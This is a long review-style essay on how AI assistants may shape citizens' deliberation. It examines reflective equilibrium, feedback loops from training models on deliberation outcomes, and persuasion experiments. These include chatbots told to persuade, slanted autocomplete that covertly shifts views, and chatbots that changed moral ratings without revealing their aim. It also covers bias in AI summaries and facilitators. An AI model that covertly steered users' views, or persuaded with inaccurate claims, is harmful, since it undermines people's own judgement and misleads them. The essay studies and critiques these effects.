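The most widely used account of moral reflection gives little support for this hope. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that people test their judgments about particular cases against general principles and adjust both until they agree. He called the result reflective equilibrium. In the demanding version he preferred, a person considers all the relevant arguments and every principle that might plausibly fit her judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state. Real people consider only a few principles and arguments, and somebody has to choose which ones, just as somebody has to choose which facts to present.

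Rawls also accepted that one person might reach different equilibria, depending on the judgments she started with or on "the course of reflection itself". He set this problem aside, but it matters a great deal when an assistant guides the reflection.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, examined the problem with a computer simulation. Each simulated agent starts with a rule and meets cases one at a time. When the rule conflicts with the agent's intuition about a case, the agent has four choices:

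- ignore the intuition
- postpone the case
- change the rule
- become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit the rule

The model guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and its agents never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a few equilibria. Shared intuitions, the same starting rule and the same way of revising rules all helped, but agents could still reach different equilibria.

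The citizen on the gene-editing panel might face the same choices. Suppose she believes that parents should decide about their children's genes, but feels that it would be wrong for them to choose a taller child. She could put the feeling down to unfamiliarity and keep her principle, or she could narrow the principle to the prevention of disease. Either response is reasonable. But when she next considers parents who want to prevent deafness, which some people regard as a disability and others as part of a culture, the question she asks will depend on which response she chose. An assistant could influence her at that moment with a remark as mild as "many people make an exception here".

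Members may also finish with similar values if one assistant talks to all of them and tends to suggest the same response to each conflict. Organisers might take this agreement for the natural result of careful thought. The simulation suggests that people reflecting separately would probably have diverged more, though Baumgaertner and Lassiter also think that people in real communities reach agreement partly by talking to each other. Their simulated agents classify strings of yes-or-no features, so the model can show that divergence is possible, but not how common it is among people.

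If reflection has several possible end points, it is unclear what it means for an assistant to help someone reach the view she would hold on reflection. More information doesn't remove the ambiguity. Edelman and colleagues note that anyone who defines people's true preferences as the ones they would have with full information must first decide what counts as full information, which takes a value judgement from outside. The citizen also can't settle the matter afterwards by saying she is happy with her new view. The route she took gave her the values by which she now judges that view, so she would probably have been happy with a different one too.

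Some conclusions may still hold whichever route people take. The routes may lead to different views on whether to license gene editing, for example, but all lead people to reject forced editing. An organiser could then be fairly confident in the rejection of forced editing, and should be much less confident in a conclusion about licensing. Yudkowsky's scheme is similarly cautious. When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He would also make it easier for people's distant future selves to veto something than to demand it, because people need less trust to heed a warning that they will regret something than to follow an instruction they can't understand.

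The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two conscientious people reach different equilibria, they should go back to the point where they diverged, compare the decisions they made there, and ask whether either now looks like a mistake. If neither does, he accepts that both views may be justified. Two panels with different assistants could use their transcripts to do the same. If both decisions still look sound, people should still make the choice between them. An assistant that told a citizen that she had really valued one of them all along would be making that choice for her.

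### Changes of value that count as progress

An assistant need not protect people's existing values. Many changes of value are improvements, and a process that prevented them would be a poor form of deliberation.

Edelman and colleagues give the rejection of slavery as an example. In a model that treats values only as a ranking of preferences, this appears as a change of taste, even though more general moral principles supported it. They draw on philosophers who try to say when one value improves on another without first listing the correct values. A new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission, or it may explain how to choose between two that conflict. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to choose tact over honesty.

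Suppose the citizen at first counted only harms to the edited child, and then learns that the child's own descendants could inherit the change. If she starts to care about later generations as well, she can say what her earlier view left out. If her weight on harms rises only because the assistant mentioned them first, she has nothing similar to say. This is a useful difference, but it has limits. A fluent assistant could probably find an omission to justify a change in either direction, pointing one citizen to future generations and another to patients who are suffering now. The account is better at detecting changes with no reason behind them than at choosing between changes that each have one. (How to judge whether an influence is acceptable is a question of its own.)

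Leaving values alone is not neutral either. Galatolo and colleagues discuss proposals for an assistant that works out how users can follow their own moral principles. They think such an assistant risks becoming an echo chamber, since it can't help anyone whose principles are flawed. A designer could forbid some principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, but choosing which ones to forbid is already a moral judgment.

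The same difficulty affects what an assistant records about a person. Rawls suggested that people can set aside judgments they have little confidence in. Critics reply that the uncertain judgments may be the important ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels a vague attraction to equality and liberty. If he leaves out whatever he is unsure of, he loses the ideas most likely to change his mind. An assistant that built a profile from his firmest statements and tailored its explanations to fit would deprive him of much the same ideas.

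Galatolo and colleagues favour an assistant that sets out the moral considerations, shows its reasoning and leaves the decision to the user. This design seems the best available, and it treats people as able to revise their values for reasons. But the assistant must still choose which considerations to set out, so the four routes apply to it too.

### Training the next assistant on the outcome

An assistant's influence may also outlast the panel it advised if developers train the next assistant on the recorded deliberations, as Leike wants, or on public discussion that the deliberations affected.

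A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what might happen. Suppose the citizens' unassisted view is at 0 on some scale and the first assistant's position is at 10. Deliberation with the assistant moves the outcome 30% of the way from the unassisted view towards the assistant's position, to 3. The developer then trains the next assistant to hold position 3, and the process repeats.

If unassisted views stay at 0, the gap shrinks as the outcome falls from 3 to 0.9 and then to 0.27. In this case, training on deliberation corrects the assistant, because each new group of citizens pulls it back towards what they think by themselves.

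The result is different if unassisted views also move. People may adopt the outcome because they hear about it or use the same assistant in daily life. Suppose their unassisted view moves halfway to the outcome after each round.

| Round | Unassisted view | Assistant | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.77 |

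Each round leaves the gap between assistant and citizens at 15% of its previous size, and the citizens' total movement approaches

$$\frac{1.5}{1-0.15} \approx 1.8.$$

The gap between the assistant and the citizens closes in both cases, but here it closes partly because the citizens' opinions shifted, and they don't shift back. By the fourth round, the assistant and unassisted citizens are 0.03 points apart, so anyone comparing them might conclude that the assistant was unbiased. Only a record of opinion from before the first round would show the shift.

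Developers can keep training data free of AI-written text by filtering it, using older data, or paying people to write something new. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that these steps can't make the people who produce the data independent of AI again. A new survey of citizens who have never used an assistant in a deliberation might still record views that assistants helped to form.

The calculation optimistically assumes that each new assistant copies the last outcome perfectly. A real model also learns from a great deal of other material and could pick up a new slant each time. Suppose every new assistant starts 2 points beyond the last outcome. If citizens' unassisted views are fixed, the outcome settles less than 1 point from where they began. If those views move halfway, citizens soon drift by about 0.35 points per round, and nothing in the calculation stops the drift. However,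 one assembly of 99 people would hardly move a whole country's opinion that far, although a widely used chatbot might have more effect.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a stronger form of the loop, in which people also become more certain. In their model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private measurements and listens to the AI, which bases its belief on everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again when the AI repeats them. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

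Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the group becomes locked into a false belief. Otherwise everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, it takes only a little more than 0.1 for both kinds of trust to cross the threshold, though people may trust a source less when it averages over a larger group. On a value question there may be no true number to miss. Even so, people could come to feel that an independent adviser had confirmed their view when they had mostly heard an echo of it.

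Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with 100 simulated people on four contested topics, and found that opinions converged. This is weak evidence about humans, since simulated groups in Shao's experiments agreed far more readily than real groups. Qiu and colleagues also looked at WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. The range of ideas in people's own messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, but a similar drop could occur if a new version attracted different users or tasks. In some cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people learned to use the models for more things.

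Several things could weaken the loop, including fact-checking by people and abilities that models acquire without learning from human opinion. Qiu and colleagues leave open how strong these effects are. Fact-checking would probably help least on value questions, because a population's views could drift far without anyone saying anything false.

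## What one-to-one AI conversations do to knowledge and moral views

An assistant can contribute to a loop like this only if it changes the people who talk to it. Most experiments on this question have one person talk to one model, and several find that people know more afterward.

Voters already ask chatbots about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their choice. (A differently worded question in the same survey gave 9%.)

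In a randomised trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine, and then rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Chatbot users learned about as much as search users and took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less.

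The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people misinformed, but weaker evidence that they match search. The average gain was 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model, and the difference between the tools was only 0.02. But the uncertainty around that difference runs from 0.09 in favour of search, about a third of the average gain, to 0.13 in favour of chatbots, which is half of it. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. To show that the tools are equivalent, the whole range of uncertainty would have to fit inside that band, and it extends past it on both sides.

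Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found similar results in two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and roughly as much as people who used Google. All these trials involved short sessions. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the British work, that the pattern may change as developers release new models.

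Participants in the British trial also rated progressive and conservative views on the same four topics. Researching a topic with either tool moved them towards the progressive views by 0.23, nearly as much as it improved their knowledge. The trial can't show why. The facts may support those views on these topics, or the sources behind both tools may lean progressive. An organiser who only checked that an assistant did no worse than a search engine would miss any shift common to both.

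### Questions that people get wrong alone

People could have found most of those facts without AI. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested harder questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Some judges followed a debate between two AI systems, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. Others heard from a single AI consultant, which argued for a randomly chosen answer and so was right half the time.

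| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between two AI systems | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgments went from right to wrong after the consultant's advice, compared with 8.6% after a debate. The consultant also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that debate helps people. It finds that weaker models don't benefit in the same way, which is a reason for caution about using them as cheap substitutes for human judges.

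The consultant was a harsh test, because an ordinary assistant usually tries to give the right answer. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would presumably have helped. But the result shows that people are poor at telling good one-sided advice from bad.

Some of this applies to value questions, because votes on them can depend partly on facts. Hearing two advisers also makes it less likely that one adviser's selection of facts decides the vote. But the seven-point gain doesn't carry over. Debate probably works on factual claims partly because the wrong answer is harder to defend. When the question is whether to license gene editing, both sides may be equally easy to defend, and the better debater might win on skill alone.

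### Models with instructions to persuade

Experiments on influence use three kinds of AI system, which news reports often fail to distinguish. Some researchers instruct a model to persuade people. Others build a slant into a tool that doesn't appear to argue for anything. A few study ordinary assistants that haven't been told to persuade anyone.

The largest experiments used models instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models and rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted nine minutes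 on average, although participants could collect their fee after two exchanges.

On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position, relative to a control group. A 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did. An assistant that answers questions may therefore have more influence than a written briefing with the same slant.

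The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
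| Picking the most persuasive draft (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

These results give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. When a second model picked its replies, the persuasive effect of a small open version of Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system.

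The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral outlook, or to use the sympathetic listening that campaigners call deep canvassing, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. This is awkward for Leike's division of labour, because the models had the most influence when they supplied information, which is the job he would give to AI.

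**Accuracy.** The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the later GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim under average conditions.

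The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. An organiser who removed every error from a one-sided assistant might still see much of the same shift in opinion.

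A further trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, appears to contradict this. They instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found that it affected beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. However, they randomly chose which side the persuasive model argued, and their reported comparison doesn't separate the two sides. If the model pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the shifts could cancel out in the average. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards whatever position the model defended, so opposing shifts wouldn't cancel out in their results.

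### Comparison with human persuaders

Mini-publics rely on human experts, who also persuade people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters among them chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

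| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. What did close it was slowing the AI down. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI produced about 294 words almost at once. Held to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The machine's advantage seems to have been mostly volume. (Text suits a language model, so the debaters might have done better in a room.)

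Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as much as from accurate ones. So an organiser can't rely on members' complaints, or their sense of having learned something, to judge whether an assistant is reliable.

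The effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 experiments. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

This fading is less reassuring for a mini-public than for an election campaign. The average citizens' jury in the OECD data lasts five weeks. If a conversation on the first day moved members' opinions by 10 points, about 4 points might remain when they voted, unless later discussions or evidence weakened the effect further. The jury's recommendation would also stand after its members' opinions had drifted back.

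### Writing tools with a built-in slant

An AI writing assistant can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

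Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and could insert them by pressing a key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

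People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unassisted group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of a conversation with a persuasive model, though the scales and topics differ. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

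Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions shifted their views. They chose to refuse, so this comparison isn't randomized. But people who refuse suggestions presumably disagree with them more than most people do, which should have made the shift look smaller.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. People again moved towards the tool's position, while the control group did not.

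The researchers also warned some participants before they wrote that the AI was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Roughly three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

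It isn't clear why the tool works. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written or infer their opinions from it, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, and they measured only short-term effects.

This result bears on Tessler and colleagues' suggestion that an assistant help people word their opinions for the mediator. If the assistant's suggestions were biased toward one side, the mediator could represent every written opinion faithfully and still produce a slanted statement. Letting participants vote on the statement might not correct the slant, because by then they might sincerely hold the opinions the assistant had suggested.

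### Advice on moral questions

In the persuasion and writing experiments, people gave views on policy, where facts and values mix. Other researchers have studied moral judgments more directly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice on a moral dilemma before judging it. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, and only some of it came with an argument. The advice influenced people's judgments with or without an argument. The researchers suggest that people find a dilemma burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves them of it.

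By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, while recommendations without reasons had less effect. This difference bears on whether such advice steers people, because if advice has as much effect without reasons as with them, the reasons can't account for much of the effect. Since the two experiments disagree, it would be safest to assume that an assistant's verdict can have some influence of its own.

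Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

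The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to change the participant's rating of each without revealing that aim. For the other four, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a side at random.

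| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations can change people's moral values for at least two weeks, and that the effect grows. The differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance, so the study does not establish that growth. A problem in the design also makes it uncertain whether the effect lasted at all.

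### A drift that looks like persuasion

People don't give exactly the same rating twice. Someone who rates an act 8 may have been in a severe mood or misjudged the scale, and will probably rate it a little closer to their usual view next time. Because of this regression to the mean, high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise even if nothing happens in between. In this experiment the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so its persuasion went in the same direction as regression to the mean.

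The study's overall measure of persuasion makes this worse. In the persuasion condition, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. In the control condition, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose that two acts start at 3 and 7 and drift to 4 and 6, with no influence from anyone. Under the persuasion formula, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4-3}{3}+\frac{7-6}{7}\right)\approx 0.24,$$

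while under the control formula it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4-3}{3}+\frac{6-7}{7}\right)\approx 0.10.$$

The same ratings produce more than twice as much "persuasion" in one condition as in the other. The actual scores were 0.087 and −0.020 just after the conversation, and 0.158 and 0.030 two weeks later. Part of each gap could come from the formula. The steady control average in the table has the same weakness, because high and low ratings could move closer together without changing it much.

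Teng and colleagues say they ruled this problem out. In their supplement, they split the control acts into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below it, and compared each set with the acts on which the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. This is the right comparison, and it supports their claim over the five minutes of the conversation. Ratings moved after the persuasive conversations but not after the unrelated ones. The evidence is fairly strong for strictness (p = 0.008) and borderline for leniency (p = 0.045).

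To measure change over the next two weeks, Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the third. The control acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the acts from the leniency conversations stayed where they were. They take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings shrank. For strictness, the control ratings rose, but the comparison was inconclusive.

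The experiment supports an immediate effect but leaves open how much of it remained after two weeks. A comparison of the first and last ratings, for persuaded and control acts that started equally high or equally low, would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

Even the immediate effect may be partly or wholly due to people spending more time thinking about the act. The control conversations were about cats and dogs, so only people in the persuasive condition spent five minutes considering it. That extra thought alone may make a harsh judgment milder or a mild one harsher. A neutral discussion of the same act would have tested this, and randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for a harsher or milder judgment would also have dealt with regression to the mean.

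The evidence that participants didn't notice the manipulation is also weak. They rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, but nobody asked them whether a chatbot had tried to change their mind, and it's unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about pets. In a sample of 53, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings were equal. The writing-assistant experiments are better evidence that people can miss an influence, because those researchers asked participants about it directly.

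A change in how a participant rated one act doesn't necessarily mean that her values changed. The chatbot was instructed to bring up pressures on the wrongdoer and ways to repair the harm when arguing for leniency, and foreseeable or irreversible harm when arguing for strictness. Like the citizen in the gene-editing example, a participant could have changed her verdict because she was looking at different considerations, with the same values as before.

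The participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Those ratings moved far less consistently, and arguments for leniency had no significant effect on them. A mini-public usually decides what should be done, which is closer to judging punishment than to judging immorality. The acts were also mild, and people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, which left room for ratings to move in both directions. So the result may not extend to convictions about abortion or the end of life.

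### Which kind of assistant a deliberation would use

An honest organiser would give members an ordinary assistant told to be balanced. The closest evidence is the British trial in which chatbots and search engines had similar effects. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that ordinary models also shift people's views on policy, though by less than models told to persuade. The effects of 10 points or more are therefore closer to what an organiser with an agenda could achieve than to what a well-run assistant would do.

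Researchers slanted the biased writing tools on purpose, but participants would see the same text if the slant had come from training data or a careless instruction. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries of history moved readers' views slightly even without instructions to slant them. If an official assistant had an unnoticed lean, the writing experiments suggest that most mini-public members would call it balanced and that a printed warning would not protect them. An accidental slant would probably be weaker than a deliberate one, but nobody has measured how much weaker on the questions that mini-publics discuss.

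Members may also use persuasive chatbots that the organisers did not provide. A campaign group that knew an assembly was sitting could offer the public a free chatbot instructed to argue the group's side of the issue. Members who tried it at home between assembly weekends would have little chance of noticing which of its claims were false.

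## What AI summaries and facilitators do to group decisions

Assembly members who have talked to different chatbots at home still have to reach a conclusion together. AI can influence this stage without arguing for anything. When it summarizes the discussions at 12 tables, the summary determines which remarks people hear about from other tables. When it runs the discussion at one table, the outcome may depend on which proposal it repeats and when it asks whether everyone agrees.

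### Minority views in AI summaries

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues measured how well language models summarise public opinion. They cite experiments that Small and colleagues ran in 2023 as an early warning that such summaries may neglect minorities. Those experiments used language models on Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's.

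Zhu and colleagues built a collection of opinions and ratings called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four points: how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

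Nobody can recruit thousands of people to check every summary, but an organiser who instead asks one chatbot whether another chatbot's summary is fair learns fairly little. The correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four points, so the models' ratings accounted for at most 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

The researchers therefore trained a small model on 3,600 of the human ratings. Its scores had an average correlation with people's ratings of about 0.48 across the four points, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They then used the small model to score summaries by 18 models from 0 to 1.

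They defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about American tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of those who said yes, whose scores were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content, which scored 0.036 lower than the rest across all ten questions.

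Zhu and colleagues point out that this gap is 34 times as large as the gap for randomly chosen opinions. This shows the gap is real, but the ratio is large mainly because the random gap is almost zero. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the model's scale, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point, and even 0.08 is only about 0.6.

An average of 0.3 of a point could still include serious omissions. The summaries might represent every unusual opinion slightly less well, or they might represent nine in ten normally and omit the tenth, a three-point loss for the person who wrote it. A policymaker might accept the first but should be concerned about the second. Switching to a better model would probably not help much, because the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested.

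Neither definition quite matches what people usually mean by a minority. The two sets of opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One person who claimed to hold a minority view had written only that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others thought too. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but the person who wrote it did not regard it as unusual. An organiser would worry more about a group such as the third of an assembly that opposes a recommendation. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, the views of such minorities had more than proportional weight in the final statement, but only after those minorities had read and criticised a draft.

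The study also can't show that AI summaries are worse for minorities than human ones, because it had no human summaries to compare. Any short summary of 1,000 opinions has to favour the common ones. The scoring model only roughly predicts human ratings, and it may be especially inaccurate for unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them.

The article is inconsistent about whether the order of contributions matters. Its opening summary says that models are biased by the order in which they receive opinions, but its appendix reports no consistent effect. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and checked whether the summaries represented opinions at some positions in the list better than others. The scores varied with no clear trend. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, still cite sensitivity to order as one of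 its findings. The appendix is the better guide because it describes the actual test.

### Speakers who disappear from a debate

Order did matter for longer material. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To test whether a summary preserved a speaker's contribution, they gave the summary to another model, asked it to reconstruct what that speaker had said, and compared the result with the original speech. This method detects when a summary swaps two speakers' positions, an error that standard similarity measures barely penalise.

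Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle, while GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly. Instructing the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this bias.

Splitting the work into steps did help. The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. In the fuller version, it then condenses the material under each heading across all speeches and writes the final summary from the results. The scores below are derived from the researchers' regression for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction of the speech.

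| Place in the debate | Summary in one step | Summary in several steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| End | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The remedy works partly by giving whoever spoke first less space in the summary, which seems fair. But someone who compared the summary only with the opening speeches would think it had got worse.

Two other biases remained. The summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of the loss may have occurred in those translations, which often pass through a third language. Several models also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said than of what other speakers had said, though they did not noticeably distort the other speakers' views. Phi-4's ordinary summaries omitted so many people of every party that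 this political difference became measurable only after the stepwise method had reduced the bias by speaking order.

The two studies disagree about order less than they seem to. DeliberationBank's opinions are short and many overlap, so the summary still includes a point from the middle of the list if someone else makes it too. Cunningham and colleagues count a point as preserved only if the summary attributes it to the right speaker. Reports from a mini-public usually don't name members, so the DeliberationBank test is the closer comparison for most contributions. The parliamentary result is more relevant when only one member makes a point, because nobody else's remark can stand in for it.

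Whether a summary keeps a reason may depend as much on the kind of reason as on who gave it. *DOCKET* (2026) compares language models' feedback on proposed American regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the models' claims were procedural and only 0.8% drew on experience, while 16% of the public's claims were procedural. The models were writing their own comments, so this is indirect evidence about summaries. But if a model showed the same tendency when summarizing the personal accounts that the Irish assembly heard, it would keep the legal points and lose most of the rest.

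### Live facilitators and real donations

People can at least compare a summary with what they remember saying. A live facilitator affects the discussion as it happens, so they may have no earlier version to compare it with.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied LLM facilitation with 879 participants in groups of three (846 different people, since a few took part twice). The groups decided how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. This is close to a value question, because people can reasonably prefer orphans, oceans or wildlife.

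Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities each time. Members divided the money privately, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it privately again. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the final payout, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

In the first of two studies, 204 people tried facilitators based on three models, each given only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second, 675 people did three rounds, one without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator mainly summarised what people had said. The other looked for particular problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

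| Second study, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Participants' messages | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
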